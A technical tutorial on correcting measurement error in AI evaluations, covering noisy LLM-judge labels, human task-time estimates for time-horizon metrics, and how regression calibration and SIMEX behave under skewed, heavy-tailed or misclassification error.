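# Non-Gaussian measurement error and the correction of AI evaluation scores

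## Measurement error and the two standard corrections

Measurement error is the difference between the value a researcher observes and the true value they want to know. For example, a cardiologist may want a patient's average blood pressure over several years but have only one reading from one visit. Statisticians write X for the true value, W for the observed value and U = W − X for the error. An analysis that uses W as if it were X will generally give a biased answer. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because each new case has its own error.

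Medical statisticians have worked on measurement error for decades, and two corrections have become standard. In regression calibration, the analyst replaces each noisy input with its expected true value and then fits the model. In SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), the analyst adds more noise to the data, records how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Analysts usually apply both as if the error were random, centred on zero and Gaussian (bell-shaped). That assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure readings, but it often fails for the numbers in an AI evaluation.

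Noise enters an AI evaluation in three places, one of which is the graded outcome. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives correct or safe answers can seldom pay people to read them all. Another language model or a classifier, called the judge, grades the answers instead, and some of its labels are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the judge much like a diagnostic test in epidemiology and corrects the observed rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula first used to estimate disease prevalence.

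Noise also enters through the human completion times assigned to tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated probability. Calculating this requires a completion time for each of about 230 tasks. METR (2026) uses times from people who were timed doing the task or, where there are none, a researcher's estimate.

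The remaining place where measurement error can occur is an input attached to a model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) regresses the posted prices of AI models on a capability score for each model. Nobody can observe capability directly, so Zhu estimates the score from 4,605 benchmark results, and error in the estimate carries over into the price index.

### Kinds of error

Measurement error is classical when it is independent of the true value and averages zero. Like most treatments, Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2021), in *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error*, also require the error to have constant variance and to be independent of the outcome. If several programmers attempt one task and their times scatter evenly around its true length, the error in any one programmer's time is classical. But times usually differ by ratios (one person takes twice as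 long as another) rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Spicker and colleagues repeat the usual advice for such cases, which is to change the scale so that the error becomes additive, in this case by taking logarithms.

This definition does not require the error to be Gaussian, though many authors add that assumption. The shape of an error's distribution is separate from its relation to the true value, and the two cause different kinds of problems. An error can be badly skewed and still be classical, or be Gaussian and still depend on the true value.

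Berkson error reverses the classical model. It averages zero at every *observed* value, so the true values scatter around the recorded one. It typically arises when one figure is used for a whole group. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the example of a cohort study that assigns every member of a subgroup that subgroup's mean exposure. A benchmark designer who assigns every task in a family the family's average human time creates the same kind of error.

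Measurement error is differential if it depends on the outcome, or on the group being compared, even when the true value is held fixed. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, describe a study of cervical cancer and a herpes virus in which the cheaper of two blood tests misclassified infection less often in patients with the cancer. Similarly, an AI judge has differential error if it is more likely to accept a wrong answer from one model than from another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats sharing one calibration of the judge among several models as a risk for this reason.

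Misclassification is measurement error in a category, as when a judge labels a safe answer "unsafe". It cannot be classical, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Write 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Let the judge's sensitivity Se be the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity Sp the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. On an unsafe answer the error can only be 0 or −1, and it averages −(1 − Se). On a safe answer it can only be 0 or +1, and it averages 1 − Sp. Unless the judge is perfect, at least one of these averages differs from zero, so the error depends on the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the resulting link between the observed rate p and the true rate θ:

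p = (Se + Sp − 1) θ + (1 − Sp)

With Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, a model that is unsafe in 10% of its answers appears to be unsafe in 27%.

Continuous measurements can also err in one direction. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, write such systematic error as W = ψ + θX + ε, where ψ is a constant shift, θ (not the rate in the previous formula) stretches or compresses the scale, and ε is the random part. Weak elicitation produces systematic error, because an evaluator who gives a model poor prompts, too few tools or too few attempts will record a score below what the model can do, and will do so again on the next run.

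### What classical error does to a slope

Suppose that the outcome follows a straight line in the true value, Y = a + bX + e, where e is scatter unrelated to X. The analyst has only W = X + U, with classical error, and fits the line to W instead. In a large sample the least-squares slope equals the covariance of Y and W divided by the variance of W. Since U is unrelated to both X and e, the covariance reduces to b·var(X). The variance of W is var(X) + var(U). Hence

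fitted slope = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction, called the attenuation factor, lies between 0 and 1, so classical error in a single input always flattens the line. The derivation uses only variances, so a skewed error flattens the line as much as a Gaussian error of the same variance.

In an invented example, task length is measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2). The true lengths have a variance of 4, so a typical task is two doublings, or a factor of four, from the average. A model scores 60% on tasks of average length and loses 5 percentage points with each doubling. The recorded times have classical error with a variance of 1, so a typical record is off by a factor of two. The attenuation factor is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the fitted line falls by only 4 percentage points per doubling.

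The fitted line still passes through 60% at the average length, because the errors cancel on average. The true line falls to 50% two doublings beyond that length, and the fitted line 2.5 doublings beyond it, so the model's estimated 50% time horizon is too long by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. For a model that scores 40% at the average length, the same noise makes the horizon too short by the same factor. Noise in task lengths therefore lengthens the estimated horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones, and a trend drawn through both will be too steep. The same mechanism applies to METR's estimates, but with different numbers, because METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve instead of a straight line.

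Keogh and White note that classical error can bias a slope in any direction when several inputs are noisy. For logistic regression, the attenuation factor is only approximate. Nab and Groenwold (2021) state in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* that the approximation is good when the effect is small to moderate, the error is small, or both.

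Berkson error does not bias the slope. If the true values average W wherever W is recorded, the outcome averages a + bW, so the fitted line has the right slope b. Random error in a continuous *outcome* also leaves the slope unbiased, though less precise. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) explain this in *mecor*, which describes their software for measurement error correction, and note that systematic or differential error in the outcome does bias the slope. The result for random error does not apply to a judge's label, because the label's error is never random in this sense.

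### Validation data and replicates

To undo the flattening, an analyst has to know how large the error is, and can seldom estimate that from the main dataset alone. The same shallow slope can come from a weak relationship or from a strong one flattened by error. The extra information usually comes in one of two forms.

Validation data are cases where both the true value and the noisy value are known, such as a sample of judge-graded answers that people have also carefully labelled. Replicates are repeated noisy measurements of one case, such as three programmers' times on one task. If the errors of two replicates are independent and equally variable, half the average squared difference between them estimates var(U).

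Validation data are better than replicates because they show the whole error, including its average, its shape and any dependence on the truth or on the group. Replicates show only the part that varies from one measurement to the next, because any error the repeats share cancels when one is subtracted from another. An evaluator who runs the same judge five times over the same answer learns how inconsistent the judge is, but nothing about a mistake that it makes all five times. Keogh and White note that repeats cannot identify the shift, the stretch or the correlation between errors in their systematic model. They recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting how the answer changes.

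In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, use "validation subset" only when the reference data are error-free, and "calibration subset" when the better measurement still has random error. A set of difficult answers with careful human labels may well be a calibration subset. Task times arguably have no error-free reference at all, because "how long a skilled person takes" is an average over people whom nobody has timed.

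Sherlock and colleagues caution that replicates from outside the main study may not transfer to it, because the error variance can differ between samples. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors on one benchmark and applies the resulting estimate to another takes this risk.

### Regression calibration

The method takes its name from a preliminary regression, the calibration model, which predicts the truth from the record. It runs as follows.

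1. Estimate E[X|W], the average true value among cases with a given observed value. With validation data, regress X on W in the validated cases. With replicates, regress the second measurement on the first; the second has an error that averages zero and is independent of the first, so it can stand in for X. Include in this regression any error-free inputs that the main model contains.
2. Replace W with the predicted value of X in every case.
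3. Fit the main model to the replaced values as though they were true.
4. Bootstrap the standard errors: draw a new sample of cases with replacement, repeat steps 1 to 3 on it, do this many times, and take the spread of the results.

The last step is needed because the ordinary standard errors from step 3 leave out the uncertainty in the calibration model. Nab and colleagues resample the validation subset separately from the other cases, so that each bootstrap sample keeps the structure of the original. Keogh and White also give an algebraic approximation, the delta method, and note that the uncertainty in the calibration is often small compared with the uncertainty in the slope. This may not hold when the validation set has only a few dozen labels.

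In the invented example, the calibration line has a slope of 0.8, so a task with a recorded length four doublings above the average gets a calibrated length 3.2 doublings above it. This shift towards the average makes sense because a very long recorded time is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The refitted line falls by the correct amount, 4/0.8 = 5 points per doubling. With one noisy input, dividing the uncorrected slope by the attenuation factor gives the same answer, and many analysts do only that.

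When the main model is a straight line, the correction is exact in large samples. In a logistic regression it is approximate, but Spicker and colleagues report that it generally reduces the bias and that the fitted probabilities are often quite accurate even where the coefficients are not. The error must also be non-differential, a condition on which Keogh and White say the method "relies crucially". If only replicates are available, the error must be classical as well. Validation data remove that requirement, because a regression of X on W corrects for a constant shift or a stretched scale as well as noise.

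### SIMEX

Cook and Stefanski introduced SIMEX in 1992. It requires only the error variance and a main model that a computer can refit many times, not a model of X given W. The steps below follow *Simulation-Extrapolation* (Stefanski and Cook, 1993).

1. Choose a grid of noise levels λ, commonly 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Each λ states the variance of the added noise as a multiple of var(U).
2. At each level above zero, simulate a number of new datasets by adding to every W an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance λ·var(U). The total error variance is then (1 + λ)·var(U).
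3. Fit the main model to each simulated dataset and average the estimates at each level.
4. Fit a curve, the extrapolant, to these averages as a function of λ. The usual choices are a straight line, a quadratic, and the ratio form a + b/(c + λ).
5. Read the curve at λ = −1, where the total error variance (1 + λ)·var(U) is zero.

The R package documented in Lederer and Seibold (2019), *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models*, uses this grid by default, with 100 simulated datasets per level and a quadratic extrapolant. Many published SIMEX results probably used these defaults.

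The choice of extrapolant is the weak point, and the invented example shows how much depends on it. With infinitely many tasks and simulations, the averages in step 3 would be these:

| Added noise λ | Total error variance | Fitted slope (points per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −3.64 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −3.33 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −3.08 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −2.86 |

A straight line fitted to the five slopes gives −4.52 at λ = −1. A quadratic gives −4.85, and the ratio form gives the true value of −5.00 because the attenuation formula is a ratio in λ. All three curves pass close to the five points. Real data also have sampling noise, and an analyst looking at the plot may have little reason to prefer one curve over the others.

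A quadratic tends to undercorrect because it bends at a constant rate, while the true curve tends to bend more sharply as it nears −1. Stefanski and Cook knew about this undercorrection but were not very concerned, because they thought a little of it could lower an estimate's total error by making the estimate less variable.

The shortfall can be larger than "a little". Nab and Groenwold applied both methods to records of pregnant women, with systolic blood pressure as the noisy input and serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as the outcome. Four readings per woman gave a reliability (the attenuation factor, when there is one input) of about 0.6. The uncorrected slope was 1.18 μmol/L of creatinine per 10 mmHg. Regression calibration raised it to 2.04 and SIMEX to 1.67. The intervals were wide, from 0.22 to 4.23 for regression calibration, so we can't tell from the real data which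 estimate is closer to the true slope.

In their simulations the true slope is known, so the bias of each correction can be measured. Across a range of sample sizes and reliabilities, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for SIMEX. The 95% intervals from SIMEX contained the true slope in a median of 85% of runs. SIMEX had a slightly smaller mean squared error, 0.005 compared with 0.006 for regression calibration. All the simulated error was Gaussian, and the analysis had correct information about its variance, so the extrapolation in SIMEX probably caused the bias. A SIMEX estimate that falls short of the true slope is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the error was non-Gaussian.

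### Where the Gaussian assumption enters

Regression calibration requires E[X|W], but the error need not be Gaussian. When X and U are independent and both Gaussian, E[X|W] is exactly linear in W. With other distributions it is usually curved, but analysts often fit a straight line anyway. Spicker and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider the straight line acceptable for non-Gaussian data if the error variance is small enough.

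If the main model is linear, wrongly assuming that the calibration model is also linear does not bias the slope, because the correction uses only variances and covariances. Keogh and White can therefore state that their regression of one replicate on another requires no assumption about the joint distribution. The Gaussian assumption matters when the main model is curved, such as a logistic model of pass and fail, and the analyst has forced E[X|W] to be linear. With validation data, the analyst can plot X against W and fit a curve if the points don't follow a straight line.

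Standard SIMEX makes the Gaussian assumption in step 2, where it adds Gaussian noise. The sum of two independent Gaussian errors is Gaussian, so if U is Gaussian, each simulated dataset looks like the output of a noisier version of the same instrument, and extrapolating the curve to λ = −1 estimates the result from an instrument with no error. If U is not Gaussian, the simulated datasets mix two kinds of noise, and extrapolating to λ = −1 may not remove the original error.

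Stefanski and Cook give the example of estimating exp(μ) from n measurements of μ, each with Gaussian error of variance σ². The obvious estimate, the exponential of the sample mean, is too high on average by a factor of exp(σ²/2n). Adding noise of variance λσ² to each measurement raises it by a further factor of exp(λσ²/2n), so setting λ = −1 divides by exp(σ²/2n) and cancels the bias exactly. Stefanski and Cook stress that the cancellation depends on knowing σ², on finding the exact form of the curve, and on normality. If there is instead a single measurement whose error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance is still 1, but the error inflates the estimate by a factor of 1.54 on average while SIMEX divides by 1.65. The corrected estimate is then about 6% too low on average. This mismatch does not arise for the slope of a straight line, because only the variance of the added noise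 matters there.

An analyst does not have to add plain Gaussian noise to the raw values. METR multiplies its task times by lognormal noise, which is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the logarithm of time. For categories, Lederer and Seibold's package includes a variant called MC-SIMEX, which adds noise by introducing more wrong labels. The analyst supplies a table of misclassification probabilities, and the program applies it with increasing strength, then extrapolates back to a grader that makes no mistakes.

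## Theory: random error that is skewed or heavy-tailed

Skewness and excess kurtosis describe most of the ways classical error can depart from a Gaussian shape. Skewness, written γ, is the average cubed error divided by σ³, where σ is the error's standard deviation. It is positive when the longer tail is on the side of overestimates. Excess kurtosis, written κ, is the average fourth power of the error divided by σ⁴, minus 3. It is large when a few errors are very big.

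| Error distribution | Skewness γ | Excess kurtosis κ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 0 | −2 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with an exponential tail on each side) | 0 | 3 |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom | 0 | 6 |
| Exponential, shifted to average zero | 2 | 6 |

How much the shape of the error distribution matters depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In a large sample, it makes no difference for the slope of a straight line. It usually makes a small difference for a gently curved model and can make a very large one for the tail of a distribution.

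### Straight-line models

The attenuation factor contains only variances, so dividing a fitted slope by it gives the right answer for any error with a finite variance. Cao (2016), in *Linear Regression with Laplace Measurement Error*, writes the corrected slope as cov(W, Y) / (var(W) − σ²) and points out that it requires no assumption about distributions. SIMEX shares this property. Song, Ayub and Shi (2021), in *Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error*, give the exact curve that the slope follows as noise is added:

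b × var(X) / (var(X) + (1 + λ)σ²)

At λ = −1, the curve equals the true slope b. The derivation assumes Gaussian error, but any other error distribution with the same variance gives the same curve.

These are large-sample results. In a small simulation with a true slope of 1 and Gaussian error, Cao found that the corrected slope had a mean squared error of 20.9 with 30 cases, 1.17 with 50 and 0.08 with 100. This is probably because var(W) − σ² can come close to zero by chance in a small sample, which makes the estimate extremely large in magnitude.

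Heavy tails also make σ² harder to estimate. If the analyst averages the squared errors from n validated cases, the sampling variance of that average is σ⁴(2 + κ)/n. With t-distributed error on 5 degrees of freedom, the analyst needs four times as many validated cases as with Gaussian error to reach the same precision. With pairs of replicates, 2 + κ/2 replaces 2 + κ, so the analyst needs 2.5 times as many pairs as with Gaussian error. A t-distribution with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, and the estimate then converges even more slowly.

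The calibrated value of a single case also depends on the shape of the error distribution. In the invented example of task lengths, the true lengths had a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, in squared doublings. If both are Gaussian, calibration follows a straight line that multiplies the recorded distance from the average by 0.8, so a task recorded at 10 doublings above the average is placed at 8. If the true lengths are Gaussian but the error is Laplace, the calibrated length levels off at 4√2, or about 5.7 doublings above the average, because a very extreme record is mostly error.

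This difference matters for a logistic main model but not for a linear one. An analyst who knows the error's shape and variance can compute the curved version from the observed values alone. For Gaussian error, Cao quotes Tweedie's formula, E[X|W] = W + σ²g′(W)/g(W), where g is the density of the observed values. Cao also derives a counterpart for Laplace error.

### The small-error expansion

Let f be a smooth curve, such as the S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to a model's chance of completing it. Expanding f(X + U) around the true value X and averaging over the error gives

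average of f(X + U) = f(X) + (σ²/2) f″(X) + (γσ³/6) f‴(X) + ((3 + κ)σ⁴/24) f⁗(X) + …

The leading bias depends on the error's variance and the curvature of f, not on the shape of the error distribution. Skewness enters in the σ³ term and excess kurtosis in the σ⁴ term, so their effects shrink faster than the leading bias as σ decreases. Ayub and Song (2021), in *Extrapolation Estimation for Parametric Regression with Normal Measurement Error*, derive a similar expansion for the fitted parameters of a nonlinear regression, in which the leading bias is also proportional to the error variance.

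The same series shows how much of the bias SIMEX removes. Stefanski and Cook explain the extrapolation to λ = −1 with imaginary numbers. The added noise is √λ·σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw, so at λ = −1 it becomes iσZ, with i the square root of −1. They call this "anti-measurement error". If U is Gaussian, every power of U + iσZ averages zero, and only f(X) remains in the series. For any other shape with variance σ², the square of U + iσZ still averages zero, but the cube averages γσ³ and the fourth power κσ⁴. SIMEX with a perfect extrapolant therefore leaves a bias of

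(γσ³/6) f‴(X) + (κσ⁴/24) f⁗(X) + …

It removes the leading term whatever the shape of the error. This probably explains why many authors have found SIMEX robust to non-Gaussian noise.

Each entry in the table below is the largest bias that the term can cause anywhere on a logistic curve, in percentage points of probability. Here σ is the typical amount by which the error shifts the log-odds of success.

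| σ (log-odds) | Leading variance term, any shape | Skewness term, exponential error | Kurtosis term, Laplace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

When σ is 0.5 or less, correcting only for the variance removes most of the bias. At σ = 1, the skewness term is nearly as large as the variance term and the omitted terms are no longer negligible, so the last row of the table gives only an order of magnitude. The expansion also assumes that the error's moments are finite. For t-distributed error with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, the fourth-power term is infinite, so the series can't be used to estimate the bias, even though the bias is finite on a bounded curve such as the logistic.

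The choice of extrapolant causes errors of similar size. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the bias of SIMEX with a straight-line extrapolant as order σ⁴, the same order as the effect of excess kurtosis. A quadratic extrapolant reduces the extrapolation bias to order σ⁶, but the kurtosis term remains of order σ⁴. For small errors, skewness is therefore a more serious departure from the Gaussian than heavy tails, and a symmetric heavy-tailed error may cause no more bias than a poorly chosen extrapolant.

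### SIMEX under Laplace error

SIMEX is not robust in general. According to Ayub and Song, *Simulation extrapolation estimation in parametric models with Laplace measurement error* (Koul and Song, 2014) proves this and gives examples.

The argument uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of an error U is the average of exp(itU), computed for every frequency t. It equals 1 at every frequency only if U is always zero, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent errors is the product of their separate ones. Write z = σ²t²/2. Gaussian error has the characteristic function exp(−z), Laplace error has 1/(1 + z), and the Gaussian noise that SIMEX adds has exp(−λz). The totals are therefore:

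- Gaussian error: exp(−(1 + λ)z), which is exactly 1 at λ = −1.
- Laplace error: exp(−λz)/(1 + z), which is exp(z)/(1 + z) at λ = −1, or about 1 + z²/2 when z is small.

The z²/2 term is the expansion's kurtosis term in another form. At z = 0.1 the total is 1.005, so SIMEX treats slowly varying curves almost correctly. It rises to 1.36 at z = 1 and 2.46 at z = 2. No real error has a characteristic function above 1, so the extrapolated estimate does not correspond to any dataset, with or without noise.

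Ayub and Song show the consequence in a Poisson regression, where the outcome is a count with mean exp(θX). The extrapolated likelihood peaks at the true θ when the error is Gaussian, but not when the error is Laplace and the added noise is Gaussian. They do not say how far the peak moves, but their equations can be solved numerically when X is Gaussian. Let X and the error both have a variance of 1, so that half the variance of the recorded input is noise. If the true θ is 0.5, the uncorrected estimate in a large sample is 0.26 and SIMEX with a perfect extrapolant gives 0.455, which removes about four fifths of the bias. If the true θ is 1, the estimates are 0.55 and 0.79, so SIMEX removes only about half the bias. More data would not remove the remaining bias in either case.

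### The fourth-moment example

Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2023), in *Nonparametric Simulation Extrapolation for Measurement Error Models*, give an example in which the extrapolant is exactly right, so that any remaining bias must come from the shape of the error. The analyst wants the average of X⁴ but observes W = X + U, where U is symmetric around zero. Write μ₂ and μ₄ for the averages of X² and X⁴. The average of W⁴ is then μ₄ + 6μ₂σ² + E[U⁴]. After SIMEX adds Gaussian noise of variance λσ², the average becomes

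μ₄ + 6μ₂(1 + λ)σ² + 3λ²σ⁴ + 6λσ⁴ + E[U⁴]

This is a quadratic in λ, so a quadratic extrapolant fits it perfectly. At λ = −1 it gives μ₄ + E[U⁴] − 3σ⁴. Gaussian error has a fourth moment E[U⁴] of exactly 3σ⁴, and SIMEX recovers μ₄. A t-distributed error with 5 degrees of freedom has a variance of 5/3 and a fourth moment of 25, so SIMEX leaves a bias of 25 − 25/3 = 50/3, or about 16.7. (The paper prints 25/3 as the variance, but that figure is three times the variance squared.)

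How much a bias of 16.7 matters depends on the true values. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true answer is 3, the uncorrected estimate is 38 and SIMEX gives 19.7. If X has mean 5 and variance 4, the true answer is 1,273, the uncorrected estimate is 1,588 and SIMEX gives 1,290, which is close enough for most purposes.

The bias of 50/3 applies to a single reading per case. If the analyst averages two independent readings, as Spicker and colleagues do in their example, the bias that SIMEX leaves falls to 25/12, or about 2.1. Averaging halves the variance of the error and makes its distribution closer to Gaussian. Extra readings are therefore a partial remedy for heavy tails, even when the analyst still uses the standard method.

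### Matching the added noise to the error

SIMEX would work for any error if the added noise had the right shape. Even if the analyst knows that the error is Laplace, adding Laplace noise of variance λσ² fails, because the characteristic function of the total error at λ = −1 would be 1/(1 − z²), where z = σ²t²/2, instead of 1. The total error has to remain Laplace as its variance grows to (1 + λ)σ². Noise that is zero with probability 1/(1 + λ) and otherwise a Laplace draw of variance (1 + λ)σ² achieves this.

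According to Spicker and colleagues, Koul and Song's framework can be adapted to other error distributions if the analyst can specify the distribution. In *Extrapolation in parametric models with Laplace measurement error*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2022) later developed a version for Laplace error that skips the simulation step.

Spicker and colleagues propose a nonparametric version of SIMEX for analysts who cannot specify the error distribution. It replaces the Gaussian noise used in standard SIMEX with errors the analyst has observed.

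1. Collect a set of observed errors.
2. Choose a grid of whole numbers λ = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. At each λ, draw λ errors at random from the set, with replacement, and add them all to a recorded value W. Repeat this with new draws for every case.
4. Fit the main model, repeat step 3 many times, and average the estimates at each λ.
5. Fit an extrapolant to the averages and read it at λ = −1.

At each λ a record contains its own error plus λ more of the same kind. If φ is the characteristic function of one error, the total is φ raised to the power 1 + λ. At λ = −1 that is φ⁰ = 1, whatever the shape of the error. In the fourth-moment example the average becomes

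μ₄ + 6μ₂(1 + λ)σ² + (1 + λ)E[U⁴] + 3λ(1 + λ)σ⁴

Every term except μ₄ contains the factor 1 + λ and vanishes at λ = −1.

The difficult step is collecting the errors. With validation data, the analyst can subtract X from W in each validated case, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The validated cases can come from another dataset only if its errors follow the same distribution as those in the main sample. The accuracy of the correction depends on the number of validated cases, not on the size of the main sample. In simulations by Spicker and colleagues, the method failed when there were too few validated cases for the amount of noise.

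Replicates don't reveal the errors directly, so Spicker and colleagues use the average of two readings as the record and half the difference between them as the observed error. The average contains the error (U₁ + U₂)/2, while half the difference is (U₁ − U₂)/2. These have the same distribution if U is symmetric around zero, but generally not if it is skewed. For example, the average of two exponential errors is skewed, but their difference follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric, so an analyst who looked only at the differences would not detect the skewness. Spicker and colleagues show that the two distributions match even if the error in just one of the replicates is symmetric. *Deconvolution with unknown error distribution* describes symmetry as the usual assumption in work on recovering distributions from noisy data.

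Replicates do contain some information about skewness if the analyst compares their differences with their averages. When errors are skewed towards overestimates, pairs that disagree widely also tend to have high averages, because one reading in the pair has a large positive error. For independent errors, the covariance between a pair's squared difference and its average equals γσ³. The analyst can therefore check the symmetry assumption by plotting squared differences against averages. An error variance that grows with the true value would also produce a rising pattern, so the pattern does not prove skewness.

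Nonparametric SIMEX still depends on the extrapolant, and its whole-number grid can increase the error from a poor choice. In the invented example, the true slope was −5 and the uncorrected slope −4. A quadratic fitted at λ = 0, 1 and 2 gives −4.86. Fitted at every whole number from 0 to 9, it gives only −4.46, because the fit then depends heavily on noise levels far from the target. Stefanski and Cook also noticed that, in standard SIMEX, a quadratic undercorrected more when λ covered a wider range. An analyst who needs more than three grid points should probably use the ratio form.

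### When a non-Gaussian shape helps

Non-Gaussian data can contain information that Gaussian data lack. Suppose the true values X, the measurement error and the scatter around the line are all Gaussian, and the analyst has neither validation data nor replicates. The observed pairs (W, Y) then follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which five numbers describe completely: two means, two variances and a covariance. But the model has six unknowns: the intercept, the slope, the mean and variance of X, and the variances of the error and the scatter. Different slopes can therefore fit the data equally well. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) used this case to illustrate the problem of identification, which is whether even unlimited data would determine a parameter's value.

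Cao gives the range of slopes that remain possible, from the ordinary fitted slope, cov(W, Y)/var(W), to var(Y)/cov(W, Y). In the invented example, if the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, any slope from −4 to −10 fits the data equally well.

Reiersøl (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, showed when the ambiguity disappears. In Cao's restatement, if the measurement error and the scatter are independent, the line is identified whenever the true values are non-Gaussian. If the true values are Gaussian, the line is identified only when neither the error nor the scatter has a Gaussian component, meaning that neither can be written as the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent variable. Heavy-tailed measurement error is therefore not enough by itself. For example, the slope remains ambiguous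 when the error is Laplace but the true values and the scatter are Gaussian.

The simplest estimator of this kind uses third moments. Let w and y be the deviations of W and Y from their averages. If the true values are skewed and all the errors are independent, the average of w²y is b times the third moment of X, and the average of wy² is b² times that moment. Dividing the second average by the first gives the slope b without an estimate of the error variance. This works even if the error is skewed, because its third moment appears in neither average.

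The method is imprecise because third moments depend heavily on a few extreme cases. If the true values are only slightly skewed, the analyst is dividing one noisy number near zero by another. The method also relies completely on independence, which is hard to check without validation cases. It is better suited to checking another correction than to replacing validation data.

Assuming a particular non-Gaussian shape can also identify a curved model. Hong and Tamer (2003), in *A simple estimator for nonlinear error in variable models*, assume Laplace error of unknown variance and estimate the model and the variance together, with no additional data. Laplace error is convenient because its effect on an average can be undone exactly with one derivative term. For a smooth function f,

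average of f(X) = average of [f(W) − (σ²/2) f″(W)]

In the fourth-moment example, this subtracts 6σ² times the average of W² from the average of W⁴, which leaves exactly μ₄. However, the whole correction depends on the assumed shape. If the error is not Laplace, the estimated variance will generally be wrong too.

### Recovering a whole distribution

An analyst sometimes wants the distribution of the true values, not just a slope or an average. For example, a benchmark designer might ask what share of tasks would really take a skilled person more than eight hours. Recorded times are more spread out than the true times, so too many tasks usually land in the extreme tail. Deconvolution is the attempt to remove the noise from the whole distribution.

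The characteristic function of W is the product of those of X and U, so the analyst can estimate W's from the data and divide by U's to recover X's. Dividing by U's multiplies the estimate by exp(z) for Gaussian error and by 1 + z for Laplace error, where z = σ²t²/2. Both factors grow with the frequency t and magnify the sampling noise along with the signal. With σ = 1 and t = 4, the factor is 9 for Laplace error and about 3,000 for Gaussian error. High frequencies carry the fine detail of a distribution, so Gaussian error destroys much more of that detail than Laplace error does.

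The sampling noise in an estimated characteristic function is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and σ = 1, the magnified noise reaches 1, the largest value a characteristic function can take, at a frequency of about 3.0 for Gaussian error and 14 for Laplace error. A hundred times more data raises the Gaussian limit only to 3.7 but the Laplace limit to 45.

*Density Deconvolution with Laplace Errors and Unknown Variance* (Cai, Horrace and Parmeter, 2020) cites the general result, which Fan proved in 1991. The accuracy of the best possible density estimate improves only with the logarithm of the sample size when the error is Gaussian, but with a power of the sample size when the error is Laplace. The difference comes from the sharp peak of the Laplace density, which keeps its characteristic function from shrinking too quickly at high frequencies. Heavy tails don't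 explain it, because the Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the Laplace but the same slow, logarithmic type of convergence as the Gaussian.

The benchmark designer's question shows the difference in a concrete form. If g is the density of the recorded values, then under Laplace error the true share of cases above a threshold c is

share of X above c = share of W above c + (σ²/2) g′(c)

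In the upper tail g is falling, so g′(c) is negative and the true share is smaller than the recorded one. Under Laplace error, the designer needs to estimate only the slope of the density at the threshold. Under Gaussian error, the formula also includes the third derivative of g, the fifth, and all higher odd derivatives, each harder to estimate than the one before. Laplace error is even easier to correct for when estimating smoother quantities. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation in Measurement Error Models* (2017) shows that analysts can estimate certain averages over the true distribution with an error that shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√n.

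An analyst who does not know the shape of the error still has to assume one. Cai and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Meister that favours assuming Laplace error over Gaussian, because wrongly assuming Gaussian error can make the expected error of the estimate infinite, while wrongly assuming Laplace error keeps it finite. If the error is Laplace and the analyst assumes a Gaussian, the correction multiplies the true characteristic function at each frequency by exp(z)/(1 + z), the same factor that SIMEX leaves behind, which grows without limit. If the error is Gaussian and the analyst assumes a Laplace, the factor is (1 + z)exp(−z), which never exceeds 1. In that case, an analyst who has the right error variance also gets the right variance for the estimated distribution, but the distribution loses some fine detail.

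## Theory: wrong labels and one-sided error

The errors in the previous section could be skewed or heavy-tailed, but they still averaged zero at every true value. The error in a yes/no label cannot, because a judge can only err downwards on a true 1 and upwards on a true 0. The error and the truth are therefore negatively correlated. Write θ for the true rate of 1s and J for Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The covariance is then

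cov(X, U) = −(1 − J) θ(1 − θ)

The error's dependence on the true value is far more harmful than an unusually shaped error distribution. It biases simple averages, which classical error does not do, and it makes the classical corrections too large.

### Why a mean needs no correction under classical error

The average of W is the average of X plus the average of U. If the error averages zero at every true value, the second term vanishes and the mean score is unbiased, however large or oddly shaped the error is. All the bias in a graded rate therefore comes from what the classical model leaves out. It equals

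average of U = (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) − (1 − Se) θ

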